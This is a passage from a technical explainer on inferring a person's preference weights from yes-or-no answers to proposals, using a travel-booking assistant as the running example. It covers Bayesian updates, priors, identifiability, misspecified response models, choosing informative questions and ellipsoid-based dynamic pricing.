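If the agent can list the possible weights, it can compute the Bayesian update exactly. Zhu and colleagues do this in their simulations by keeping a probability for each point on a grid that covers the user's preferences, the user's sharpness and the effort of judging a proposal. They note that the approach doesn't scale directly to open-ended design tasks. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 and sum to 1, there are 11 possible combinations for two goals, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten.

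Sampling removes the need for a list of candidate weights. The agent draws a few hundred or a few thousand plausible sets of weights to approximate the posterior. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses an adaptive Metropolis algorithm for this, and Oh and colleagues use the closely related Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. In the basic version, the agent starts from one set of weights and tries a small random change. It then compares how well the old and new weights explain all the answers so far, taking the prior into account. It always moves to the new weights if they do better, and sometimes moves to them even if they do worse.

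After a yes to A, for instance, the sampler always makes a suggested move from w = 0.5 to w = 0.8. It makes a suggested move to w = 0.2 with probability 0.310 / 0.731, or about 0.42. In the long run, the share of time it spends at each weight matches that weight's posterior probability. The agent never has to add up the probabilities of all possible weights, but it has to run the sampler again after new answers. *Batch Active Learning* describes rerunning the sampler for every question as slow, which is one reason to ask questions in batches.

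The agent can update faster if it approximates the posterior with a bell curve, storing a mean and a measure of spread for each weight. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) uses this approximation for sports ratings. The mean still moves in the direction of the gradient, but the step size depends on how uncertain the agent is. If the designer holds the uncertainty fixed, the update becomes an ordinary gradient step. The chess rating system Glicko and TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online video games, also store an uncertainty for each player.

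In the travel example, the three equally likely weights have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.06. The curvature of the log-likelihood is β²p(1 − p)(x₁ − x₂)², which is about 7.1 for A. The new variance is 1 / (1/0.06 + 7.1) ≈ 0.042, and the agent uses this as its step size. A yes then moves the mean to 0.57 and a no moves it to 0.32, compared with exact values of 0.60 and 0.31. These estimates are much closer than those from the fixed step of 0.1, and later steps become smaller as the variance falls. However, the approximation gives the same new variance for both answers, even though a no is more informative than a yes (the exact variances are 0.031 and 0.048). It also cannot represent two separate groups of plausible weights, such as the low and high ones that remained after the refusals of A and B under cautious cutting.

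### Where a prior comes from

Giving every weight the same prior probability is convenient, but an agent often knows more. If it has data on other people, it can use the distribution of their weights as the prior. Suppose that 60% of the travellers on a route have w = 0.2, 30% have w = 0.5 and 10% have w = 0.8. After a yes to A, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.44 and 0.19, so w = 0.8, which describes a traveller who cares mostly about time, is still the least likely. After a second yes to A, w = 0.8 becomes more likely than w = 0.2. If a weight's prior probability were zero, no number of answers could raise it.

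Population data can also show which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that learned such patterns from other users' complete profiles. After five questions, the system predicted a new user's preferences, including some it had never asked about. Its replies matched users' stated preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the learned patterns, and choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation. But the users were simulated, and they named their preferences directly instead of accepting or rejecting proposals.

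A travel assistant could similarly guess that people who pay for speed dislike changing trains, even if it has never offered a trip with fewer changes. That guess would be about travellers in general, and the traveller's answers so far would not show whether this person is an exception.

Language models can supply a prior where no such data exist. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a model how much a traveller would pay to save an hour and convert the reply into weights. In the running example, €20 an hour would correspond to w = 20 / (20 + 10) ≈ 0.67. They then place a broad bell curve around the estimate and update it on the person's real choices using Bayes' rule. They tested this on seven survey and travel datasets, in which people chose among two to four options.

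Before the first choice, these priors predicted what people would choose 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior. The top of that range overstates the method's benefit because it comes from trips in London, where the uninformed prior was right 21.6% of the time, worse than guessing at random among four options. The language model's prior was right 61.9% of the time there, and a prior fitted to other travellers' choices was right 78.3% of the time. In three of the seven datasets, the language model prior's advantage in accuracy over the uninformed prior disappeared after a single observed choice.

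Arcanjo and colleagues also estimate how many people a designer would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. They find that it takes about 6 to 40 people when priors are scored in a way that penalises confident errors, but at most about six in all but one dataset when only accuracy counts. Details about the individual, such as age and income, added little in most cases. The models were also far too confident. The main model's plausible range had to be made about 16 times wider to be useful, so the designer has to set the spread separately. A language model's guess is therefore useful for the first few users of a new service, but a small survey soon replaces it.

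The person can also provide the prior. *APReL* (2021), a software library for teaching robots, starts from demonstrations and then updates its estimate with answers to questions. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), the system describes its inferences in plain language, and the person can confirm, remove or reclassify them. The corrections become a prior for the final estimate. This suits the travel assistant because a person can easily correct a statement like "you would pay about €20 to save an hour".

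### Letting old answers fade

All of these updates assume that the weights stay the same. But a traveller who starts a demanding job may begin to pay for speed, and their old answers then no longer reflect what they value. Under cutting, this can cause the same failure as a mistaken answer. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam note that constraints from different times may refer to different weights, so a small surviving region need not contain the current ones. Their seller loosens the old constraints and restarts the search at regular intervals. It also restarts whenever a buyer refuses a price that should have been safe.

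The regular restarts are necessary because some changes produce no refusals. If a buyer comes to value the item more, they go on accepting the old price and the seller sees nothing unusual. Likewise, a traveller who comes to value time more will keep accepting A, and the assistant will notice the change only if it proposes something like C.

With Bayes' rule, the agent can instead give older answers less weight. It raises the probability of each past answer to a power that shrinks with age, for example by multiplying the power by 0.9 after each new answer. An answer from twenty questions ago then counts about 12% as much as a new one, and the whole history never counts for more than ten new answers. Suppose the traveller has accepted A a hundred times and then changes from w = 0.8 to w = 0.2. The assistant would need 45 refusals in a row to consider w = 0.2 more likely than w = 0.8 if all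 answers counted equally, but it needs only four when older answers count less. The Kalman method has a similar effect because it increases the variance over time, which makes the next step larger.

Fading also discards good evidence if the weights have not changed. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) measured this trade-off for a program that chooses settings for communication between processors. Fading reduced the loss of one selection method from 31.6% to 6.0% after an abrupt change, and from 32.0% to 13.1% under gradual change. It added almost no loss when conditions were stable. Fading improved a second method, which already kept testing alternatives, by less than one percentage point after the abrupt change. Fading is probably more harmful for a travel assistant, because each answer it receives carries at most one bit and it needs to keep most of them.

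Some systems test statistically for a change and reset the estimate only when they detect one. *NCCL-BOT* recommends this for runs of ten thousand decisions or more, which is far more than one traveller will provide. With so few answers, the assistant cannot tell from one surprising refusal whether the traveller's preferences have changed or the traveller misread the price. It could make the same proposal again later, since the traveller is unlikely to misread the price twice.

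## What the answers can and cannot identify

An assistant that keeps asking will usually become more confident in its estimate, but not always more accurate. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited answers of the given kind would determine it. If two people with different values would accept every available proposal with the same probabilities, the assistant cannot tell them apart from their answers, however many it collects. For instance, answers to D alone never identify w.

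Having too few answers is a separate problem, which the agent can solve by asking for more. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives the minimum number of answers needed to tell whether an option raises or lowers its value to a person by a given amount. For an amount of 0.5 and an error rate of at most 5%, the minimum is 4 answers at β = 2 and 325 at β = 0.2, but no number is enough at β = 0.

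A person's mistakes can help identify what they value. If a traveller makes no mistakes, their answers to the four proposals show only whether w is below 1/3, between 1/3 and 2/3, or above 2/3. If the traveller follows the logistic rule with a known β and c, how often they accept A in the long run is enough to determine w, because each w gives a different share of acceptances. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for comparisons between courses of action. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, a traveller who errs one time in ten regardless of the stakes accepts A 90% of the time at any w above 1/3. An assistant that assumed the logistic rule with β = 2 would conclude that w is 0.70 in every such case.

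### Caring more or erring less

The probability of acceptance depends on β(w·x − c). If the weights w and the threshold c double while β halves, every probability stays the same. Making the weights sum to 1 rules out this rescaling, but β then includes the overall scale, so a high β could mean either that the traveller answers carefully or that the outcome of the trip matters a great deal to them.

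If one traveller has β = 4 and another has β = 2, the first may care twice as much or may just read the offers more closely. This ambiguity is harmless when the assistant books for one traveller, since the ratio between the weights is the same either way, but it becomes a problem when the assistant books for two friends and has to decide whose wishes come first.

Xing shows that answers identify only the sum of a default tendency and β times the difference in value, and that neither a prior nor more answers of the same kind can separate the parts. People who split evenly between two options may find them equally good, or may have failed to notice a large difference. β also varies a lot between people. In an existing data set that Xing analysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope of the curve linking their answers to the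 true difference varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70.

Response times revealed more than the answers did about how much the bars differed. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A response time carried about 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for the answer itself. People were judging angles, not value, so a travel assistant would have to check whether hesitation over a train also means that the choice is close.

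Another remedy is to add questions that compare a value with fixed thresholds. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that estimate both the average value of a chatbot's reply and how much that value varies. Doubling all the averages and standard deviations leaves every comparison between replies unchanged. They therefore add two yes-or-no labels for each reply, which record whether its value exceeds a low and a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply's value exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If the values follow a bell curve, their average and standard deviation must both be 1.

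### Goals that move together

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify differences in value only over the range of comparisons people made, so the weight of a goal that no proposal changes stays unknown. The weight of a goal that changes often can be just as hard to learn if that goal always changes along with another.

Suppose the traveller has a third goal, fewer changes of train, and on this route every hour saved also removes one change. One traveller has weights of 0.5 for time, 0.3 for money and 0.2 for changes. Another has weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For both, the gain is 0.7 times the hours saved plus 0.3 times the tens of euros saved, so they accept every such proposal with the same probability. To tell them apart, the assistant has to propose a train for which time saved and changes removed differ, such as a slow direct one that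 arrives an hour later, costs €10 less and removes a change. Its gain is 0 for the first traveller and 0.6 for the second, so at β = 2 and c = 0 they accept it with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.77.

If the assistant doesn't record changes of train, it attributes their weight to travel time. It estimates that the traveller with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would pay €23 to save an hour, but the true figure is under €7. Its predictions are perfect as long as time and changes keep varying together in the same way. If it then proposes a train that saves two hours, costs €20 more and has the same number of changes, it expects a gain of 0.8 and an acceptance probability of 0.83, but the real gain is −0.2 and the real probability is 0.40.

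Xing describes a similar effect in models trained on people's comparisons of chatbot replies. If people habitually prefer concise answers or familiar formats, the fitted values can include that habit and fit the data just as well, so the designer cannot detect the problem from the data.

The effect of an omitted goal on the estimates depends on how the goal varies across proposals. Suppose every proposal uses a train company that the traveller distrusts. The distrust lowers the gain by the same amount each time, so it looks like a higher threshold. If only some proposals use that company, with no relation to time or price, the refusals it causes look like noise and lower the estimate of β.

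### A rejection that expresses a belief

The traveller may also reject a proposal because they think it will fail. Suppose proposal A, which saves two hours for €10, depends on a tight connection. A traveller with w = 0.8 believes they have a 50% chance of making the connection, and that missing it would mean spending the €10 without saving any time. The gain from A is 1.4 if they make the connection and −0.2 if they miss it, so the expected gain is 0.6. A traveller with w = 0.53 who is certain of making the connection expects the same gain and accepts equally often. An assistant that ignored beliefs would therefore estimate that an hour is worth about €11 to the first traveller, instead of €40.

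*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers preferences and beliefs together. In one example, a person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. If they believed the shop was open, the route suggests they like noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route isn't evidence about whether they like noodles. The model therefore assigns a probability to each explanation.

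Seeing more refusals of A would not be enough for the travel assistant to work out why the traveller refuses it. The assistant would learn more by changing the traveller's beliefs or the consequences of a missed connection. It could show how often the connection has worked, or offer a taxi if it fails. If the traveller then accepts A, they probably refused it before because they doubted the connection.

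### Two people with the same answers

So far the assistant has known β and c. Now suppose it has to learn them from the same answers it uses to learn w. Person 1 has w = 0.8, β = 2 and c = 0. Person 2 has w = 0.65, β = 4 and c = 0.25, so this person cares less about time than person 1, answers more reliably and wants a clear improvement before changing a booking. An hour is worth €40 to person 1 and about €19 to person 2.

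| Proposal | Sum of the two features | Person 1 accepts | Person 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| B | 1 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| C | −1 | 0.690 | 0.231 |
| D | 2 | 0.881 | 0.953 |

For A, person 1's gain is 1.4, and β(w·x − c) is 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. Person 2's gain is 0.95, and 4 × (0.95 − 0.25) is also 2.8. For B the result is −0.8 in both cases. If x₁ is the number of hours saved and x₂ the tens of euros saved, the general formulas are

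Person 1: 1.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

Person 2: 2.6x₁ + 1.4x₂ − 1

Subtracting the first from the second leaves x₁ + x₂ − 1. The two people therefore give the same answers, on average, to every proposal whose features sum to 1, such as a train that saves three hours and costs €20 more. An assistant could make hundreds of different proposals of this kind without learning anything about which person it was dealing with.

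These two belong to a larger family, since any w above 0.5 fits the answers to A and B perfectly if β = 1.2 / (2w − 1) and c = (0.8 − w) / 0.6. For example, w = 0.6 works with β = 6 and c = 1/3. Even if the assistant rules out negative thresholds, w could be anything from just over 0.5 to 0.8, and an hour could be worth anything from €10 to €40. Bayes' rule leaves the odds between persons 1 and 2 exactly as they were in the prior. The posterior for w may still look narrow, but only because the prior was narrow.

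Knowing c would have been enough to identify w and β. With c = 0, A and B give two equations that only w = 0.8 and β = 2 solve. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a related result for models trained on preferences. In general, many sets of values fit the data equally well, but the best-fitting set is unique once the value of one reference action is known.

If c is unknown, the agent needs a proposal whose features do not sum to 1, such as D. Because D's gain is 1 for everyone, its acceptance rate directly gives β(1 − c), which is 2 for person 1 and 3 for person 2. Together with the acceptance rates for A and B, this value determines all three unknowns. A proposal that doesn't help the agent learn the weights can therefore still be useful when the agent also has to learn how the person answers.

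On average, it takes about seven answers to C to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one of these two people, but 70 to 100 answers to D. B and C are mirror images, so using both was redundant for a flawless traveller, but here they together measure the threshold. If c = 0, as for person 1, the acceptance probabilities of B and C add up to 1. For person 2 they add up to only 0.54, because someone with a positive threshold is reluctant to change the booking in either direction.

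### What a price adds

Because one of the traveller's goals is money, the ratio w / (1 − w) gives the value of an hour in tens of euros, and β cancels out. Economists use this step to turn yes-or-no answers into amounts of money. *Welfare Evaluations in Contingent Valuation Experiments with Discrete Responses* (Hanemann, 1984) shows how to make logistic models of such answers consistent with people choosing what is best for them, and how to derive monetary values from the fitted models. Hanemann and Kanninen later corrected some errors in that analysis.

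With a threshold, the switching price is the price at which the person is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal. For a proposal that saves h hours, this price is (wh − c) / (1 − w), in tens of euros.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching price for one hour saved | €40 | €11.43 |
| Switching price for two hours saved | €80 | €30 |
| Difference, the value of an hour | €40 | €18.57 |

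If the assistant asked person 2 only about one-hour savings, it would estimate the value of an hour at €11.43, which is too low because this person's reluctance to rebook reduces the price they will pay. That reluctance reduces the prices for one-hour and two-hour savings by the same €7.14, so subtracting one price from the other removes its effect.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly argues for asking people what they would pay when collecting data to train language models. Suppose one model answers one question better and a second model answers another question better. Two people may agree on which answer to each question is better but disagree about which question matters more. Their comparisons of the answers are then identical, even though they prefer different models. The amount each person would pay for each improvement shows how much it matters to them.

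Prices don't put different people's values on a common scale. A rich traveller may offer €40 for an hour that matters less to them than an hour does to a poor traveller who offers €10.

The switching prices also depend less on the logistic curve than the other calculations do. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1985, in *Semiparametric Analysis of Discrete Response*, that yes-or-no choices can identify the weights, up to a common scale, even if the distribution of the errors is unknown. His conditions are roughly these:

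- The errors have a median of zero for every combination of features. The person is then more likely to accept than reject exactly when the gain exceeds the threshold.
- No feature is a fixed combination of the others.
- At least one feature that matters to the person varies continuously and without limit, whatever the values of the others.

Price is the natural candidate for the last condition, although real prices cover a limited range. If a traveller would pay €80 extra and the most expensive train costs €50 extra, the assistant learns only that the switching price is above €50. The errors may be larger for some proposals than for others, so the method still works when a traveller reads long offers carelessly, as long as the carelessness doesn't favour one answer. But if the traveller tends to refuse offers they haven't read properly, the median error is no longer zero and the method fails.

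### Separating values from errors

All the methods so far assume something about how people turn their values into answers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude that without any such assumption, behaviour reveals nothing about a person's values. They call the rule that turns a person's values into behaviour a *planner*. Any behaviour is compatible with any values, because some planner always connects them, even if it is only the rule "do this, whatever your values are".

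The logistic rule contains an example. Reversing the signs of β, of the weights and of the threshold gives

(−β)((−w)·x − (−c)) = β(w·x − c)

A traveller who wants short, cheap journeys and usually chooses well would accept each proposal with the same probability as one who wants long, expensive journeys and usually chooses badly, so the answers cannot identify which of the two the traveller is.

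Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help choose between these rivals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program for the reversed traveller needs only a few extra minus signs. Other absurd explanations are shorter still, such as a person who has no preferences and acts from fixed habit, or one who wants to do exactly what they do and never errs. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation would also have to specify how strongly each human bias affects each kind of decision, which takes much more information. This last claim is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

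An earlier result shows that, whatever an agent does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some set of values that the person's behaviour alone cannot rule out.

Modest assumptions exclude most of the absurd explanations, a reply that Armstrong and Mindermann partly make themselves. If the designer assumes that β is positive, that rules out a traveller who prefers long journeys and chooses badly. If the designer also assumes that nobody minds arriving earlier or paying less, w must lie between 0 and 1. No set of answers could prove these assumptions, but few travellers would dispute them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

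Evans and colleagues found some evidence of this. They showed people the route of someone who set off towards a vegetarian café but went into a doughnut shop on the way. Participants who had earlier seen the same person choose the café rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation.

Assuming that β is positive isn't enough to infer what people value when they give in to temptation, because they can reliably accept an offer and still regret it. The modest assumptions are probably good enough for a choice between two trains, but they are less reliable for an assistant that offers snacks, loans or another episode of a show.

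### When the ambiguity is harmless

An agent rarely needs to know the exact weights. Skalse and colleagues compare the sets of values that fit the data with the sets that lead to the same decision. If all the sets that fit lead to the same decision, the ambiguity does no harm. An assistant that will only choose between A and B can treat persons 1 and 2 alike, because A is better for both. It can't do that when it considers C, which person 1 would want and person 2 would not.

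The harm can also appear when circumstances change. Skalse and colleagues prove that if values may depend freely on how an action turns out, answers collected under one set of odds may provide almost no information about values under another. In the example with the tight connection, the expected gain of 0.6 could be the average of 1.4 for a good outcome and −0.2 for a bad one, or it could be 0.6 for either outcome. If the railway improves and the connection works 90% of the time, the expected gain rises to 1.24 under the first possibility and stays at 0.6 under the second.

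Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this approach only classifies a problem as safe or unsafe, without measuring how much the agent could lose. They write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary set of values from those that fit the answers and act as if it were the true one. They propose to calculate each action's largest possible loss over all the sets of values that fit, and to choose the action for which this loss is smallest. That smallest worst-case loss measures how uninformative the answers are for the decision at hand.

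Suppose the assistant has unlimited answers to A and B, rules out negative thresholds, and must decide whether to make change C without asking. Across all the weights and thresholds that fit the answers, the value of C minus the threshold ranges from almost −1 to 0.4. Making the change could leave the traveller worse off by nearly 1, while leaving the booking alone would forgo at most 0.4, so the assistant should leave it alone. For D the range is from just over 0.5 to 1, so the assistant can make that change with no risk of loss, even though it still has only a vague idea of w.

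### Using the wrong response model

These calculations assume that the logistic rule is correct. The first result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed rule can produce a very large error in the inferred values. But the proof uses a person whose behaviour is unusual at exactly the actions in the data, and it needs a continuous range of actions, whereas accept-or-reject feedback offers only two.

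Their second, more useful result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the weights, curves downwards by at least some amount k. Loosely, this means that making a goal more important cannot first make an action less attractive and then more attractive again. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/k times the average error in the response model, measured as a divergence between probabilities. In tests on small grids and a moon-landing game, with simulated biases and with real players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred values.

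The guarantee doesn't cover the two-person example, because Hong and colleagues assume that the true weights are identified. The log-likelihood is flat along the family of weights that fit A and B, so k is zero and the bound is infinite. Adding D makes k positive but small, which leaves the estimate fragile.

For example, suppose person 1 follows the logistic rule with β = 2 for A, B and C but accepts D, which has no drawbacks, 95% of the time. An assistant that fits the rule to A, B and D will infer that person 1 has almost exactly person 2's values. An error of seven percentage points in a single probability reduces the estimated value of an hour from €40 to €19.

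A person's systematic errors can do more damage than random ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly making the usual assumption that a person is noisy but rational harmed inference much more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they can see both concludes that the distant reward isn't much larger.

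Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three options worth 2, 1 and 0. People attend closely when they compare the second with the third, but much less closely when the first is involved. In each pair, the better option still wins more often than it loses. But the standard model, which assumes equal attention, ranks the second option above the first even with unlimited data, because the second beats the third by a much wider margin than the first beats either.

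### Good predictions from wrong weights

Checking how well the model predicts new answers can fail to catch such errors. After enough answers to A and B, person 2's weights predict person 1's next answer to A or B exactly as well as person 1's own weights do. Holding back a random fifth of the answers for testing does not help, because the test answers come from the same proposals.

A detectable error in a model may barely affect its predictions. Xing tested whether a single score for each language model could explain 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The votes contained more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) than chance would produce, so the test rejected every possible set of scores at the 1% level. Yet predicting with the best set lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes pool many people and questions, which may explain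 the circular preferences just as well as uneven attention does.

People can also choose against their own values, so predicting their choices doesn't always identify what they value. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day and wishes they didn't. A model that predicts they will accept the next cigarette will usually be right about the behaviour but may be wrong about what they value. In another of their examples, a person chooses the doughnut shop two times out of three. A model that allows for temptation gives a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the vegetarian café, whereas a model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts.

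Economists estimate preferences largely because they need to predict behaviour under conditions that have not occurred. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark's high tax on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past sales to show directly what a cut would do, so the researchers estimated what car owners valued and simulated the market under other taxes. The forecasts depend on these estimates being right, and a good fit to sales under the old tax is only weak evidence that they are.

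### Checks on an estimate

Before relying on the estimated weights, a designer can make three checks.

1. *Variation in the features.* List the features of all the proposals so far and see whether any goal never changed or can be calculated from the others. If the threshold is unknown, add a column of ones to the list. A and B then fail, because their two features always add up to that column. With two goals and unknown β and c, the assistant needs at least three proposals that are not tied together in this way.
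2. *A second set of weights.* Fix w at a value well away from the estimate, refit β and c, and compare the fit. For person 1's answers to A and B, w = 0.6 fits as well as w = 0.8. If a distant value fits about as well, report the whole range and see whether the next decision changes within it.
3. *Held-out proposals of a new kind.* Test the model on proposals that differ in structure from those used to fit it. In the case where D misled the assistant, the fitted model predicts that the traveller will accept C 23% of the time. The traveller actually accepts it 69% of the time, and a dozen answers would usually be enough to expose the error.

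## Choosing the next proposal, and when to stop asking

Travellers accept D more often than any of the other three proposals, but the assistant learns nothing about w from their answers to it. The assistant would therefore always offer D if its only goal were to collect acceptances, and never offer it if its only goal were to learn w. A useful assistant has to pursue both goals to some extent, so it needs to measure how much it would learn from an answer and weigh that against what the proposal is worth today.

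### How much an answer can teach

The *entropy* of the agent's probabilities measures its uncertainty in bits. Entropy is the sum of each probability times the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. Three equally likely weights have an entropy of 1.58 bits. With β = 2 and c = 0 as before, a yes to A lowers this to 1.46 bits and a no lowers it to 1.12. The assistant expects a yes with probability 0.66, so on average 1.34 bits will remain. The *information gain* of a proposal is the expected fall in entropy, which for A is 0.24 bits.

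A shortcut gives the same number from the probabilities of acceptance alone:

information gain = H(average P(accept)) − average of H(P(accept | w))

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew w. For A they are 0.92 and 0.68 bits. For D both are 0.53, because knowing w doesn't help to predict the answer. An unpredictable answer is therefore not always an informative one. A traveller who tosses a coin is as unpredictable as anyone can be, and teaches the assistant nothing.

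| Proposal | Average probability of acceptance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.88 | 0 |
| A at double size (+4, −2) | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Pleasing the traveller and learning what they value are partly conflicting goals. The assistant learns exactly as much from C as from A, but the traveller accepts C about half as often, so the assistant should offer A unless it has some other reason to prefer C.

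Doubling A, so that it saves four hours and costs €20 more, doubles the information from the answer because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The traveller with w = 0.2 accepts A 31% of the time and the doubled version 17% of the time. However much the assistant scales up A, the answer can never yield more than 0.92 bits, because even an error-free answer only separates w = 0.2 from the other two values.

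The figures change with each answer. After a yes to A, asking about A again would yield 0.19 bits, while B or C would yield 0.20. They also depend on what the assistant is trying to learn. If it doesn't know β and c and has to learn them too, D's information gain is no longer zero.

### When the best plan is a poor question

The obvious policy is for the agent to propose whatever looks best under its current estimate of the person's values, as Yuan and colleagues' robot scouts do. This often works because a wrong estimate tends to produce bad proposals, which the person rejects. If the traveller with w = 0.8 misreads the price and refuses A, the assistant will infer that the traveller cares mostly about money. If it then offers B, the traveller will refuse 69% of the time, and each refusal moves the estimate back towards the truth.

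The policy fails when every candidate traveller would answer the best-looking plan in the same way. Suppose the traveller makes the same journey every week, and each week the assistant can offer either A or D as a change to the standing booking. Multiplying each gain by its probability of acceptance gives an average value of 0.88 for D and 0.52 for A. The assistant therefore offers D, learns nothing, and faces the same choice the following week. If the traveller has w = 0.8, A would have been worth 1.32, so they lose 0.44 every week. The assistant would switch to A if the traveller accepted it twice, but it never offers A.

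A bad recommendation does more harm in Keinan and Ben-Porat's example of a website with two equally common types of visitor, because a visitor who dislikes a recommendation leaves for good. Recommending what looks best at each step means always choosing the category that both types like about equally, which averages 4.01 likes per visitor. Always choosing the category that one type loves and the other dislikes averages 9.55, because half the visitors leave almost immediately but the rest stay for an average of 19 likes. This second policy has the higher average but serves one type of visitor worse. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the shortfall from always choosing what looks best can be arbitrarily large.

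Ban and Keskin (2021), in *Personalized Dynamic Pricing with Machine Learning*, used data from an American online car-loan company to test a policy that deliberately experiments with prices. It outperformed policies that always charge the price that currently looks best, and its expected revenue over six months was 47% higher than that of the company's own past decisions. Because the 47% is a comparison with the company's past pricing, it doesn't measure the value of experimenting on its own.

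An agent may not need to experiment if the options it can propose already vary enough. *Ellipsoids for Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2017) mentions work by Qiang and Bayati in which a seller who never experiments does well, because the products differ enough to reveal what each feature is worth. A travel assistant that always offers the best available train may see enough variety too if the railway changes its timetable and fares every week. But if a traveller has the same two options every Monday, the assistant needs to experiment.

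### Cutting an ellipsoid of possible weights

Online pricing has the most developed theory of how to mix learning and earning. In *Feature-Based Dynamic Pricing*, Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme (2020) consider a seller who receives a new product each period, such as a night in a particular flat. As before, the value is a weighted sum with unknown weights, and the market accepts any price up to that value.

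Their method keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the weights still considered possible. For each product the seller takes these steps:

1. Find the lowest and highest value that the product could have, given the weights in the ellipsoid.
2. If the two are within a small tolerance ε of each other, charge the lowest value. The product will certainly sell, but the sale teaches the seller nothing.
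3. Otherwise, charge the price halfway between them.
4. Use the answer to discard half of the ellipsoid, and draw the smallest new ellipsoid that contains the other half.

For example, a seller of rail upgrades may not know what an hour saved or a change of train avoided is worth to the market. The seller starts with a circle of possible values centred on €20 for each, with a radius of €20. The first upgrade saves an hour and avoids no changes, so it could be worth anything from €0 to €40. The seller charges €20 and someone buys it, so an hour must be worth at least €20. The smallest ellipse around the remaining half-circle is centred at about €26.67 for an hour and €20 for a change, and covers €13.33 to €40 for the hour.

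The next upgrade saves an hour and avoids a change. Given this ellipse, its value lies between €20 and €73.33, so the seller charges the midpoint, €46.67.

The update needs little computation. Write a for the centre, M for the matrix that describes the ellipsoid's shape, and d for the number of features. The possible values of a product with features x run from x·a − √(xᵀMx) to x·a + √(xᵀMx). If b = Mx / √(xᵀMx), then a sale moves the centre to a + b/(d + 1), a refusal moves it to a − b/(d + 1), and in both cases the new matrix is

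M′ = d²/(d² − 1) × (M − 2/(d + 1) × bbᵀ)

The new ellipse readmits hour values between €13.33 and €20, which the sale had just ruled out. Cohen and colleagues first tried keeping the exact region, but proved that the worst-case losses of this method grow exponentially with the number of features, because the halfway price need not halve the region. If the region is shaped like a cone in ten dimensions, a cut halfway up removes only the tip, which is less than a thousandth of the volume. An ellipsoid is symmetric, so a cut through its centre always removes half, and even after the rounding-up the volume falls by at least a fixed proportion.

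A small volume doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. In the example, the range for the hour narrowed, but the range for a change widened from €0–40 to roughly −€3 to €43. Ten such cuts in the same direction would shrink the range for the hour to under 2% of its original width but more than quadruple the range for a change. The tolerance in step 2 prevents this, because upgrades that only save time no longer trigger a cut once the seller knows the hour's value well enough.

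Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the seller charges a halfway price at most 2d² ln(20R(d + 1)/ε) times, where R is the largest possible size of the weights. For R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 69 times for two features and about 2,000 for ten. These limits are for the worst case, in which an opponent picks the products to make learning as slow as possible.

In one respect, a travel assistant has an easier job than the seller, who has to price whatever product arrives and so can choose where to cut but not in which direction. Cohen and colleagues point out that a market researcher designing a survey can choose the direction too. An assistant with many trains to pick from is closer to the researcher, and can aim its next proposal at the trade-off it has the least information about.

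### What learning costs over many offers

The usual yardstick for such methods is *regret*, the revenue that the seller misses by not knowing the weights from the start. With T offers,

regret = sum over all T offers of (value − revenue)

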